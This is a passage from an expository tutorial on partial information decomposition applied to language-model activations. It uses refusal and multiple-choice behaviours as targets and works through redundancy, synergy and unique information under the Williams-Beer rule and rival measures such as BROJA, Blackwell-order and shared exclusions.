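# Partial information decomposition of neural network activations: redundancy, synergy and discrete model behaviour

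## Why measuring activations one at a time is not enough

Partial information decomposition is a method from information theory that splits the information several variables carry about a target into parts: what only one variable provides, what each variable provides on its own, and what the variables provide only in combination. Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed it in 2010, and researchers have since applied it to subjects including brains, gene regulation and labour markets. Here, the variables are numbers inside a neural network, and the target is something the network does.

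A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, then produces words again. Activations are the numbers in the middle, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. An activation can be a single number, such as the output of one artificial neuron, or a vector with thousands of entries, and it varies continuously. Here, a behaviour is a discrete fact about the output, such as whether the model refuses or complies, or which of four answers it picks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) read activations at the last position before the model's response begins and used a classifier to label responses as refusals or compliance. This gives a table in which each row holds the continuous activations for one prompt and a discrete label for the response.

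*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as research that looks past a model's outputs to find out what it has learned and what makes it behave one way and not another. Much early interpretability work trained small classifiers to predict sentence length or syntactic categories from a layer's activations, and by 2019 it had identified many kinds of information present in networks. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. Listing the information in a network also doesn't show how the pieces combine, which is what makes many behaviours interesting.

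Refusal is one such behaviour. Earlier work traced it to a single direction in a model's activation space, whereas Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to particular kinds. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave small language models two-step riddles, one of them about *The Lion King* with the answer "Scar". Overwriting 12 selected neurons with their values from a simpler question changed the answer to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 to find which combinations were enough to change the answer, which a list of important neurons would not show. On the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. Among the riddles whose answer changed when the full group was overwritten,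 two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 cases, depending on the model.

Scoring components one at a time can also miss important ones. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Some heads in GPT-2, an early language model, are backups that take over when the main heads are disabled, and these score low on the standard one-at-a-time test. An alternative score also missed some heads, giving values near zero when a head's importance depends on other heads being active at the same time.

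Those experiments intervene on the network. The same trouble appears in pure observation, where a little arithmetic is enough to show it.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone has looked at anything else. For a target T whose outcomes t have probabilities p(t), it is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

in bits. Suppose a model refuses half of a set of prompts. Its behaviour then has an entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. If it refuses only a quarter of them, the entropy is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits, because "comply" is now a decent guess. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy is also a ceiling: no set of activations, however large, can carry more than 1 bit about a choice between refusing and complying.

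Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty once another variable is known:

I(A;T) = H(T) − H(T|A),

where H(T|A) is the entropy of T that remains, on average, after one has seen A. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, describe two linked coins that each look fair alone but land the same way 80% of the time. Put the sign of an activation in place of one coin and the behaviour in place of the other, so that a positive sign goes with refusal four times in five and a negative sign with compliance equally often. Before looking, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterwards the odds are 80 to 20, which has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so the activation carries 0.28 bits about the behaviour. That may look small for a predictor that is right four times in five, but bits do not scale like accuracy.

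Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so it detects any statistical relationship, linear or not. But it doesn't describe the form of the relationship. The value would still be 0.28 bits if positive signs went with compliance. Timme and Lapish similarly note that we can know two neurons share 0.05 bits without knowing whether one excites or inhibits the other.

### Two cases where separate values mislead

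Take two activations, A and B, and a model that refuses half the time.

In the first case, A and B are copies of each other. Both are positive whenever the model refuses and negative whenever it complies. Each carries 1 bit about the behaviour, so adding their separate values counts the same bit twice and gives 2 bits, although the behaviour has only 1 bit of entropy. Networks can easily contain such duplicates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal worked example in which two internal nodes copy a binary input and the output is on if either node is on.

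In the second case the four combinations of signs are equally common, and the model refuses exactly when the signs agree. Someone who sees only that A is positive learns nothing about whether the model will refuse, since B is then positive half the time and the model refuses half the time. The same holds for B. Each sign alone has zero mutual information with the behaviour, but the two signs together determine it, so together they carry 1 bit of information about it. This is the exclusive-OR function with its output reversed. A researcher who ranked activations by their individual mutual information with the behaviour and kept only the top of the list would discard both.

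Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) give a more everyday example in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. If someone sends the same plain message in two letters, the recipient needs only one of them, but if they send an encrypted message in one letter and the instructions for decrypting it in another, the recipient needs both.

### What ordinary information theory can recover

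One can also measure the pair by treating A and B as a single variable, computing the joint information I(A,B;T), and subtracting the two separate values. In the copied case, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. When the behaviour depends on whether A and B agree, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 bit. A negative result suggests repetition, and a positive one suggests combination.

The trouble is that real activations can do both at once. To see what the comparison measures, it helps to name the parts. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed that the information two sources carry about a target consists of four:

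- redundant information, R, which each source provides on its own;
- unique information from A, written U_A, which A provides and B does not;
- unique information from B, written U_B, which B provides and A does not;
- synergistic information, S, which is available only from the two together.

The copied activations are pure redundancy, and the agreement of signs is pure synergy. If A tracks the behaviour perfectly while B never changes, all the information about the behaviour is unique to A. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, associate redundancy with robustness, because the information survives the loss of one carrier, and synergy with fragility, because the failure of a single element can destroy the information.

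The parts must add up to the quantities that information theory already defines:

I(A;T) = R + U_A

I(B;T) = R + U_B

I(A,B;T) = R + U_A + U_B + S

Subtract the first two lines from the third. The unique parts cancel, one R survives with a minus sign, and what remains is

I(A,B;T) − I(A;T) − I(B;T) = S − R.

So the comparison measures only synergy minus redundancy. This quantity is much older than the decomposition. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information* (2016) credits it to McGill in 1954, as interaction information, and to Bell in 2003, as co-information. Some authors reverse the sign, but here it is always synergy minus redundancy. Williams and Beer used a small system with half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy to show how badly this quantity can mislead. The system's co-information is zero, the same as for a system with neither.

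Conditional mutual information cannot separate what A contributes alone, U_A, from what it contributes only in combination with B, S. The information that A adds about T once B is known, I(A;T|B), equals I(A,B;T) − I(B;T), which is U_A + S. Since this is calculated from the same measurements as before, it adds no new constraint.

### Three equations and four unknowns

The three equations above contain four unknowns, which is how Riedl and Rosas describe the difficulty. More than one split can therefore fit the same measurements. Once any one part is fixed, the equations determine the other three.

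*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) illustrates this with a toy system. The target is three independent fair bits, as if a model chose among eight equally likely answers. Source A contains the first bit, the second bit, and a scrambled copy of the third, which is flipped or not according to a random key. Source B contains the second bit and the key. The first bit is unique information because only A has it, the second is redundant because both sources have it, and the third is synergistic because recovering it requires both A's scrambled copy and B's key. A alone carries 2 bits about the target, B alone carries 1, and together they carry 3.

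In a simpler version of the system, A contains only the first two bits and B only the third, with no key or scrambling. A alone again carries 2 bits, B alone 1, and the pair 3. In the everyday sense of the words, though, A and B share no information, and none of the information requires combining them.

| System | I(A;T) | I(B;T) | I(A,B;T) | S − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
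| Agreement of signs | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Three bits, one shared and one scrambled | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Three bits, divided between the sources | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, and their measurements allow R to be anything from 0 to 1 bit, with S always equal to R. The measurements determine R and S for copies and sign agreement only because those two systems are extreme. If no part may be negative, redundancy cannot exceed the smaller of the two separate values, which leaves exactly one solution for each of these systems.

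Ordinary activations will seldom be this simple. Suppose we pair the earlier activation, whose sign matches the behaviour four times in five, with a second one that is equally accurate and makes its errors independently. Each carries 0.28 bits and the pair carries 0.46, so synergy minus redundancy is about −0.10 bits. Redundancy must then be between 0.10 and 0.28 bits, and synergy between 0 and 0.18. Collecting more prompts would not narrow these ranges, because the theory does not determine where in them the values fall.

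To complete the decomposition, we have to add a definition of what it means for two sources to provide the same information. Williams and Beer proposed one that takes the smaller of the two sources' contributions for each outcome of the target, then averages over outcomes. Their general framework has been adopted much more widely than this definition. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010 and find no consensus on which is best. Some of the properties people want from a measure of redundancy contradict one another, so no single measure can have them all.

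Applying the decomposition to a trained network raises the questions of what the split reveals about the model and how far an estimate of it can be trusted. A large synergy value describes how activations and behaviour vary together across prompts, but it takes further argument to show that the network uses those activations jointly. Signs are easy to count, but real activations are continuous, often high-dimensional, and known only from a finite sample of prompts. Estimates of all three mutual informations therefore contain errors, and all of these errors carry over into synergy, which is usually calculated last, by subtraction.

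## How the Williams-Beer rule splits information about a behaviour

To complete the decomposition, Williams and Beer define redundancy by measuring the information each source provides about each outcome, then comparing the sources outcome by outcome. Mutual information averages over outcomes, so two activations can each carry 0.3 bits about a behaviour even though one mostly helps to recognise refusals and the other mostly helps to recognise compliance.

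### Specific information

The surprise of an outcome t is log₂ 1/p(t), so rarer outcomes are more surprising. If a model refuses a quarter of its prompts, a refusal has a surprise of 2 bits and compliance 0.415 bits. Once we know that an activation has the value a, the probability of the outcome changes from p(t) to p(t|a), and its surprise changes accordingly. Specific information is the average drop in surprise over the activation values that occur with outcome t.

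For a continuous activation it helps to turn this around and look at how the activation's distribution differs from one outcome to another. By Bayes' rule, the ratios p(t|a)/p(t) and p(a|t)/p(a) are equal, so specific information is

I(T=t;A) = ∫ p(a|t) log₂ [p(a|t) / p(a)] da.

Here p(a) is the activation's density across all prompts, and p(a|t) is its density across prompts where the outcome was t. Barà, Antonacci and colleagues (2024) use this form in *Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* to apply the Williams-Beer rule to a discrete target with continuous sources. They use natural logarithms, so their values are in nats.

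The integral is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each refused prompt, we calculate how many times more common its activation value is among refusals than among all prompts. The divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios. If the activation has the same distribution among refusals as it has overall, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the activation provides no information about refusal. Otherwise the divergence is positive.

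The comparison is between the distribution for refusals and the distribution for all prompts, not the one for compliances. Swapping the two distributions would generally give a different number.

### A model that refuses only when two conditions hold

Suppose activations A and B are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and the model refuses only if both are positive. For example, A might be positive when a request concerns something dangerous, and B when it asks for practical instructions. Barà and colleagues used the same arithmetic to test their method, though their example did not involve refusals.

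The four combinations of signs are equally common, so the model refuses a quarter of the time and the behaviour has an entropy of 0.811 bits. A and B together determine the behaviour, so together they carry all 0.811 bits.

Across all prompts, A has a density of 1 between −0.5 and 0.5. Among refusals, A is always positive, so the same total probability fits into half the range and the density is 2. The ratio of the second density to the first is 2 at every value that occurs among refusals, and its base-2 logarithm is 1. A alone therefore provides 1 bit about refusal.

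Compliance covers the other three combinations of signs, and A is positive in only one of them. Among compliances, A is positive a third of the time and negative two thirds of the time, compared with half and half overall. The ratios are 2/3 and 4/3, which gives

(1/3) log₂(2/3) + (2/3) log₂(4/3) = −0.195 + 0.277 = 0.082 bits.

Weighting the two outcomes by how often they occur gives 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits, which is the mutual information between A and the behaviour. The values for B are the same. None of these values would change if the activations followed a bell curve centred on zero, because the behaviour depends only on the activations' signs.

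One term in the compliance calculation is negative. When A is positive, the probability of compliance falls from 3/4 to 1/2, so A provides −0.585 bits of information about compliance on those prompts. The average is still positive because negative values of A, which make compliance more likely, are twice as common as positive values among compliances.

Williams and Beer discuss two other quantities that have been called "specific information" and that also average to the mutual information. One takes the amount by which each activation value reduces uncertainty about the behaviour as a whole, and averages it over the values that occur with a given outcome. In the example, a positive A makes refusal and compliance equally likely, which raises the entropy from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. Since refusals occur only when A is positive, this measure would give A −0.189 bits about refusal, even though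 a positive A doubles the probability of refusal. Williams and Beer chose the divergence because it measures information about the particular outcome, and they cite a proof that it is the only measure of specific information that is always non-negative.

### From the smaller value to the four parts

The Williams-Beer redundancy, written I_min, takes the smaller specific information for each outcome and averages over outcomes:

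R = I_min(T;A,B) = Σ p(t) min[I(T=t;A), I(T=t;B)].

The idea is that if one source provides 1 bit about refusal and another provides 0.4, then at most 0.4 bits can be common to both. Rearranging the three equations that tie the parts to mutual information then gives the rest:

U_A = I(A;T) − R

U_B = I(B;T) − R

S = I(A,B;T) − I(A;T) − I(B;T) + R

For the model that refuses only when both activations are positive, the inputs to these formulas are as follows, in bits.

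| | Refuse (probability 0.25) | Comply (probability 0.75) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0.082 | 0.311 |
| B alone | 1 | 0.082 | 0.311 |
| Smaller of the two | 1 | 0.082 | 0.311 |
| A and B together | 2 | 0.415 | 0.811 |

Redundancy is 0.311 bits. Each activation's unique information is 0.311 − 0.311 = 0 bits, and synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

The half bit is the information B adds, on average, when A is already known. If A is negative, the model will comply, so B adds nothing. If A is positive, refusal and compliance are equally likely and B determines which occurs, so it adds 1 bit. A is positive half the time, which gives an average of 0.5 bits. None of this information is unique to B, so all of it is synergy.

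Because A and B provide equal amounts of information about each outcome, the rule assigns as much redundancy as the equations allow. Williams and Beer show that redundancy equals the full information from every source if and only if, for each outcome, all the sources provide the same amount. The earlier pair of activations that each match the behaviour four times in five also meets this condition. Its redundancy could lie anywhere between 0.10 and 0.28 bits, and I_min puts it at 0.28, with 0.18 bits of synergy and no unique information.

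### Why independent activations can be redundant

A and B have some redundancy even though they are independent, because redundancy concerns the information each provides about the behaviour. The model will comply if either A or B is negative, so on the quarter of prompts where both are negative, either one is enough to predict compliance.

Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the mechanism that turns sources into an outcome. They distinguish it from source redundancy, which is already present as correlation between the sources. *Invariant components of synergy, redundancy, and unique information among three variables* (2017) shows the difference using a target that is again positive only if both inputs are, with inputs that range from identical to independent. Redundancy falls steadily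 from 1 bit when the inputs are identical to 0.311 bits when they are independent, and all of that remaining 0.311 bits is mechanistic.

*Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) disputes this, arguing that two sources can have redundant information about a target only if their entropies overlap. The entropies of independent sources do not overlap, so redundancy would be zero in our example. Each activation would have 0.311 bits of unique information, and synergy would fall to 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits.

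This view has the advantage that redundancy would always indicate a correlation we could check for. But it conflates whether A predicts B with whether A and B provide the same information about the behaviour. Later definitions have mostly followed Harder and colleagues on this example. Their measure, which they designed to fix a fault in I_min, also gives 0.311 bits of redundancy. According to *Partial Information Decomposition as a Unified Approach* (2015), two other frameworks give the same redundancy, again with 0.5 bits of synergy and no unique information.

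The agreement is not complete, though. Riedl and Rosas work through a definition from data privacy, in which synergy is the most information someone could reveal about the behaviour without revealing anything about A alone or B alone. The most informative disclosure allowed is whether the two signs agree. The model always complies if the signs differ, but if they agree it refuses half the time, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the synergy is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The synergy of this function could therefore be 0.189, 0.311 or 0.5 bits, and a researcher who reports a value needs to name the definition used.

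When sources are independent, their joint information about the behaviour is at least the sum of the information each carries separately, so synergy is at least as large as redundancy. Mechanistic redundancy between independent activations therefore always comes with synergy. It also doesn't show that one component can act as a backup for another. This model would never refuse if either A or B were forced to be negative, however much information the other activation still carried about its original behaviour.

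### Sign agreement and irrelevant activations

If the model instead refuses exactly when the signs of A and B agree, A is positive half the time whether the model refuses or complies. A's density given either outcome equals its overall density, so A has zero specific information about either outcome. The same is true of B, so I_min assigns the whole bit to synergy.

At the other extreme, the model refuses whenever A is positive, and B varies independently and has no effect. A provides 1 bit about each outcome and B provides none. The smaller value is zero for both outcomes, so redundancy is zero. All of A's information is unique to A, and knowing B as well adds nothing.

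Barà and colleagues connect these two cases with a simulation that keeps the sign-agreement rule but varies how often B is positive. If B is always positive, the signs agree exactly when A is positive, so B is irrelevant. Between the two cases, the bit is divided into unique information and synergy. With B positive on 90% of prompts, A is positive in 90% of refusals and 10% of compliances, and it carries 0.531 bits of unique information. The remaining 0.469 bits are synergy.

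Suppose a model refuses only when activations A and B are both positive. If B is positive on 80% of prompts, A usually decides the outcome. A then provides more information than B about both refusal (1 bit against 0.322) and compliance (0.350 bits against 0.070). The Williams-Beer rule calculates redundancy from the smaller value for each outcome. Both smaller values are B's, so only A has unique information.

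| Model refuses when | B positive | R | U_A | U_B | S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are positive | 50% | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.811 |
| Both are positive | 80% | 0.171 | 0.439 | 0 | 0.361 | 0.971 |
| Signs agree | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signs agree | 90% | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Signs agree | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last three rows, the model follows the same rule and only the mix of prompts changes, yet the information about its behaviour goes from all synergistic to all unique. The four parts describe a model together with a set of prompts, so two researchers who study the same activations on different prompts can both correctly report very different splits.

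Riedl and Rosas recommend testing an analysis on small systems like these before trusting it on larger ones. The test is whether it recovers the known parts for copies, exclusive-OR and AND, which requires both inputs to be positive. They also include a target made of two independent sources side by side, which separates definitions that agree on the other systems. For AND, the correct answer depends on the definition, as the competing synergy values show.

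### Why a discrete behaviour suits the rule

In each of these examples, either the same source has the smaller value for both outcomes or the two sources tie. The rule therefore gives the same redundancy as taking the smaller of the two mutual informations. This simpler calculation is itself a definition of redundancy, called minimum mutual information, which Riedl and Rosas describe as standard for Gaussian variables.

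Williams and Beer give an example where the two definitions differ. To apply it to behaviours, suppose a model refuses, complies or asks a clarifying question, each a third of the time. A is positive when the model refuses and negative otherwise, and B is positive when it asks a question and negative otherwise. A provides 1.585 bits about refusal, since a positive A makes refusal certain, and 0.585 bits about each of the other two outcomes. Likewise, B provides 1.585 bits about questions and 0.585 bits about each of the other two.

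A and B each carry 0.918 bits about the behaviour on average, so minimum mutual information gives a redundancy of 0.918 bits and no unique information, even though the two activations clearly differ. I_min instead takes the smaller of the two activations' information values for each outcome. That value is 0.585 bits every time, so redundancy is 0.585 bits, and A and B have a third of a bit of unique information each. The remaining third of a bit is synergy, because recognising compliance with certainty requires both activations.

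The Williams-Beer rule needs a list of outcomes, with a probability for each and a set of prompts on which it occurred. A discrete behaviour, such as refusing or complying, meets these requirements. If the target were continuous, an exact value would hardly ever occur twice, so a researcher would have to model how the activations' distribution changes with the target. The activations can be continuous because the rule only compares their densities.

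When the target is discrete, its entropy caps the total information about it, and since no part is negative, it caps each part too. In the running example the target's entropy is 0.811 bits, so a synergy of 0.5 bits is 62% of the maximum.

The limit is much lower for rare behaviours. If a model refuses 1% of prompts, the entropy of its refusal behaviour is only 0.081 bits, so even if all of that were synergy, it would be far below the half bit in the example. Riedl and Rosas advise dividing the values by the target's entropy or by the total information before comparing conditions or models.

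Mutual information is symmetric, but Williams and Beer point out that the parts of the decomposition depend on which variable is the target. In the running example, if we make the sign of A the target and use B and the behaviour as sources, synergy is 0.189 bits instead of 0.5. A statement that two activations "are synergistic" is therefore incomplete without a stated target.

### What non-negativity guarantees

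Williams and Beer prove that none of the parts can be negative under I_min. For two sources, redundancy is the average over outcomes of the smaller specific information value. It cannot be negative because specific information is a divergence, which is never below zero. Unique information cannot be negative because the smaller value for an outcome never exceeds A's own value or B's.

For each outcome, synergy is the specific information from the pair minus the larger of the two separate values. In the example, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 bit for refusal and 0.415 − 0.082 = 0.333 bits for compliance, for an average of 0.5 bits when weighted by the probability of each outcome. Knowing a second activation can make the actual outcome look less likely on a particular prompt, but averaged over all prompts with that outcome, it never lowers the specific information, so synergy cannot be negative either.

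Most alternatives lack such a general guarantee. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, 10 keep all parts non-negative for two sources, and only three, including I_min and minimum mutual information, do so for three or more. Some of the others allow negative parts on purpose because their designers treat a negative value as misinformation, as on prompts where A is positive but the model complies. I_min averages those prompts with the ones where A correctly indicates the behaviour, so a positive result can hide much misleading evidence.

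The proof of non-negativity applies to exact probabilities, so estimates from a finite sample of prompts can still be negative. Non-negative values can also be mislabelled. With four possible answers, I_min can assign a full bit of redundancy to two activations that provide entirely different information. Non-negativity does not determine which split is correct. If we assume that independent activations cannot be redundant, the running example splits into 0 bits of redundancy, 0.311 bits unique to each activation and 0.189 bits of synergy, all of which are non-negative.

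## When equal amounts of information are mistaken for the same information

The Williams-Beer rule compares how much information each source provides about an outcome, without checking whether the sources provide the same information. When a model chooses among four answers, this can make the entire decomposition wrong.

Suppose a model picks hot tea, iced tea, hot coffee or iced coffee, each on a quarter of prompts. Activation A is positive for tea and negative for coffee. Activation B is positive for hot drinks and negative for iced ones. The two signs are independent, so each activation seems to carry one bit about the model's choice that the other does not.

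Take hot tea. A is positive on every hot-tea prompt but on only half of all prompts, so A provides log₂ 2 = 1 bit about that answer. The same reasoning gives 1 bit for B, and 1 bit from each activation about each of the other three drinks. I_min takes the smaller of 1 and 1 every time:

R = 4 × 0.25 × min(1, 1) = 1 bit

U_A = U_B = 1 − 1 = 0 bits

S = 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit

B carries no information about whether the drink is tea or coffee, and we can read each feature from a single activation. A researcher who took the decomposition at face value would wrongly conclude that A and B duplicate each other, and that half of the information about the answer appears only when we look at both.

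A second model has the same four answers, and each of its sources is a pair of activations. One activation in each pair shows whether the drink is tea or coffee, so both sources contain that bit. The other two activations have random signs that match if the drink is hot and differ if it is iced, so that bit requires both sources. As in the first model, each source provides 1 bit about every answer and the two together provide 2, so I_min gives the same split. That split is correct for the second model but not for the first, and the four numbers can't be used to tell the models apart.

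Harder and colleagues raised this objection and proposed a requirement to rule it out, the identity property. If the target is simply the two sources side by side, their redundancy should equal the mutual information between them:

R(A, B; target = (A, B)) = I(A;B).

In the drinks example, the target amounts to the two signs, which are independent, so redundancy is 0. Each activation then has 1 bit of unique information, and synergy is 0. A weaker version, independent identity, applies only when the sources are independent. Of the 19 measures that Liardi and colleagues compare, 13 satisfy it, but I_min and minimum mutual information do not.

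The problem also occurs when activations track their features imperfectly. *Redundancy and Synergy in Multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell Order* (Kolchinsky, 2026) tests a case in which the target has two independent continuous features and each source is a noisy measurement of a different feature. Each source carries half a bit about the target, and minimum mutual information counts that half bit as redundant.

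### Does the answer really have two features?

If the drinks are only labels, nothing marks the groupings made by A and B as the features of the answer, although the usual defence is that we put those two features there ourselves. Call the drinks 1, 2, 3 and 4. A separates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4, while B separates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. We could equally well describe each drink by A's grouping and a new one that puts 1 and 4 together against 2 and 3.

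The activations do overlap in what they rule out. When the answer is 1, A rules out 3 and 4, and B rules out 2 and 4, so both rule out 4. A measure called shared exclusions quantifies this overlap. If one observer sees only that A is positive and another sees only that B is positive, both know that at least one of the signs is positive. That rules out iced coffee (4) and raises the probability of hot tea (1) from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits. The other drinks give the same value, so redundancy is 0.415 bits, each activation has 0.585 bits of unique information, and synergy is 0.415 bits.

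In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) use this measure to argue that a definition can violate the identity property without confusing the amount of information with its content. The argument seems sound, although Makkeh is not neutral, having helped to devise shared exclusions. It does little to defend I_min, because Matthias and colleagues agree that I_min confuses the two, and the observers in this example share 0.415 bits, not a whole bit.

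The defence relies on relabelling invariance, the principle that renaming the outcomes, or replacing a source's values one-to-one, should not change the split. Matthias and colleagues compare this to forecasting the temperature, where we can't be nearly certain in Celsius and unsure in Fahrenheit. All 19 measures in the review satisfy the principle, including those that give zero redundancy for the drinks, so it does not refute the identity property for two sources. But it weakens the intuition behind that property, because judging the features to be "obviously different" depends on how we chose to describe the answers.

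### Three activations force a choice

With a third activation, C, the conflict can be proved. C is positive for hot tea and iced coffee and negative for the other two drinks, so its sign shows whether the signs of A and B agree. Any two of the three signs are independent and together identify the drink.

1. Because A and C together identify the drink, we can rename the four answers after the signs of A and C. The target is then a copy of two independent sources, so independent identity makes their redundancy 0. Relabelling invariance makes it 0 under the original names too. The same argument works for A with B and for B with C.
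2. If no two activations have any redundancy, the 1 bit that each provides must be separate from the others, which makes 3 bits.
3. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of only 2 bits. Three separate bits cannot fit into 2 unless some other part is negative.

Therefore, no measure for three or more sources can combine relabelling invariance, independent identity and non-negative parts. Johannes Rauh and colleagues first proved a version of this result using the full identity property and a further assumption about adding a source. Matthias and colleagues show that the weaker property, independent identity, is enough without the further assumption. They also point out that the original proof relied on an unstated assumption of relabelling invariance.

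A measure can have any two of the three properties, but not all three. The three measures in the review that keep every part non-negative for three or more sources all violate independent identity. Other measures keep independent identity and allow negative parts. A measure could also drop relabelling invariance, which Liardi and colleagues consider a viable option but Matthias and colleagues call the least negotiable of the properties. Dropping it seems a poor choice for studying a model's behaviour, because two researchers could record the same drinks, one as four codes and the other as two yes-or-no columns, and get different splits.

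With only two sources, nobody has to choose. The measure called BROJA, described below, satisfies all three properties.

A second theorem, which does apply to two sources, shows that redundancy can't obey the chain rule that mutual information obeys. Under that rule, the information about a two-part answer equals the information about the first part plus the information about the second part once the first is known. If redundancy obeyed it too, we could analyse a complicated behaviour one feature at a time. To see why it can't, we can describe each drink by its type (tea or coffee) and by whether the signs of A and B agree.

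We can measure redundancy about the type first, then about whether the signs agree. B carries no information about the type, so redundancy is 0 bits. Once we know the type, A carries no further information about whether the signs agree, so redundancy is again 0 and the total is 0 bits. We can also measure in the opposite order. Neither activation alone carries information about whether the signs agree, so redundancy is 0 bits. But once we know whether they agree, either activation is enough to determine the type, so redundancy about the type is 1 bit and the total is 1 bit.

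The two orders give the two disputed answers, 0 and 1, for the same model. Matthias and colleagues use this example to prove that the chain rule, non-negative parts and relabelling invariance cannot all hold. Liardi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using only the chain rule and the basic axioms that Williams and Beer set for any redundancy measure. So if we measure redundancy about one feature of an answer, then redundancy about the next feature given the first, the sum is generally not the redundancy about the whole answer.

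Both theorems concern discrete variables in general. They leave open whether some measure could keep all the properties within a restricted class of systems.

### How the main rivals define the parts

**Minimum mutual information** sets redundancy to the smaller of I(A;T) and I(B;T). It is easy to calculate and gives the highest redundancy possible without making any part of the decomposition negative. But it never assigns unique information to the weaker source, whatever that source's information is about. In the drinks example, it gives the same split as I_min.

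**BROJA** takes its name from the initials of Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. Virgil Griffith and Christof Koch proposed the same measure independently. It holds fixed how A relates to the target and how B relates to the target, but allows the relationship between A and B to vary. Among all the joint distributions that satisfy these constraints, it finds the one in which the pair carries the least information about the target. Whatever the real pair carries beyond that minimum is synergy:

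S = I(A,B;T) − min I_Q(A,B;T),

where Q ranges over the allowed distributions. The other three parts then follow from the usual equations.

In the drinks example, each answer fixes both signs, so BROJA has nothing to vary. The minimum information the pair can carry is therefore 2 bits, and synergy and redundancy are both 0. In the running refusal example, A and B are both positive whenever the model refuses. When it complies, each is positive a third of the time, but in the real model never on the same prompt. BROJA can rearrange the compliances so that the positive signs always coincide, which makes B's sign always match A's. The pair then carries only 0.311 bits, so synergy is 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

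That rearrangement also draws the most criticism. Liardi and colleagues report the complaint that BROJA overestimates redundancy by correlating the sources in ways the real system does not. BROJA also gives a full decomposition only for two sources.

**Blackwell-order measures** are based on a ranking of sources named after the statistician David Blackwell. B is at least as informative as A about a behaviour if we could imitate A by adding noise to B, without looking at the behaviour again. Blackwell proved that this is true exactly when B is at least as useful as A in every decision problem. *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy* (Kolchinsky, 2019) defines redundancy as the most information a variable can carry if every source is at least as informative as that variable. Union information, which is the information available from at least one source, is the least a variable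 can carry if it is at least as informative as every source. Synergy is the information the sources jointly carry beyond the union information.

This ranking shows that equal amounts of information can mislead even when a model only refuses or complies. Suppose it refuses half the time. Activation A reveals the behaviour with certainty on 27.8% of prompts and reveals nothing on the rest. Activation B always indicates either refusal or compliance and is right on 80% of prompts. Each provides 0.278 bits about refusal and the same amount about compliance, so they are completely redundant under I_min. But B is better for guessing on every prompt, since guesses from A are right only 64% of the time, while A is better for someone who may abstain but must never be wrong. Adding noise to either activation cannot turn it into the other. BROJA gives 0.171 bits of redundancy here, and Kolchinsky's measure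 gives 0.129.

Kolchinsky's union information and synergy always equal BROJA's, but his redundancy can be lower because he defines it separately. As a result, the four parts need not add up to the total. Kolchinsky argues that we have no reason to expect the rule relating the sizes of unions and intersections of sets to hold for information. Matthias and colleagues reply that if redundancy and unique information do not add up to what A provides, at least one of them is misnamed. Because the parts need not add up, Kolchinsky's redundancy can satisfy independent identity for any number of sources and never rise when we add a source. Kolchinsky reports that, of six multi-source measures applicable to Gaussian variables, only his has both properties.

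**Shared exclusions** compares the probability of the actual outcome before and after we learn what both observers know. For observed values a and b, that is the statement "A is a or B is b". Redundancy is the average of

log₂ [p(t | A = a or B = b) / p(t)]

over prompts. The measure obeys the chain rule and works for any number of sources, but shared knowledge can be misleading, which makes the average negative. Take the model that refuses exactly when two independent signs agree, and suppose both are positive. The observers both know that at least one sign is positive. Of the three combinations that remain, only one has matching signs, so the probability of refusal falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Redundancy is log₂(2/3) = −0.585 bits. Each activation then gets 0.585 bits of unique information about a behaviour with which it has no mutual information at all. Matthias and colleagues give a coherent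 account of this: what each observer knows beyond the shared part cancels the damage. Still, anyone who reads "unique information" as something one could extract from that activation alone will be misled.

### What happens to the refusal example

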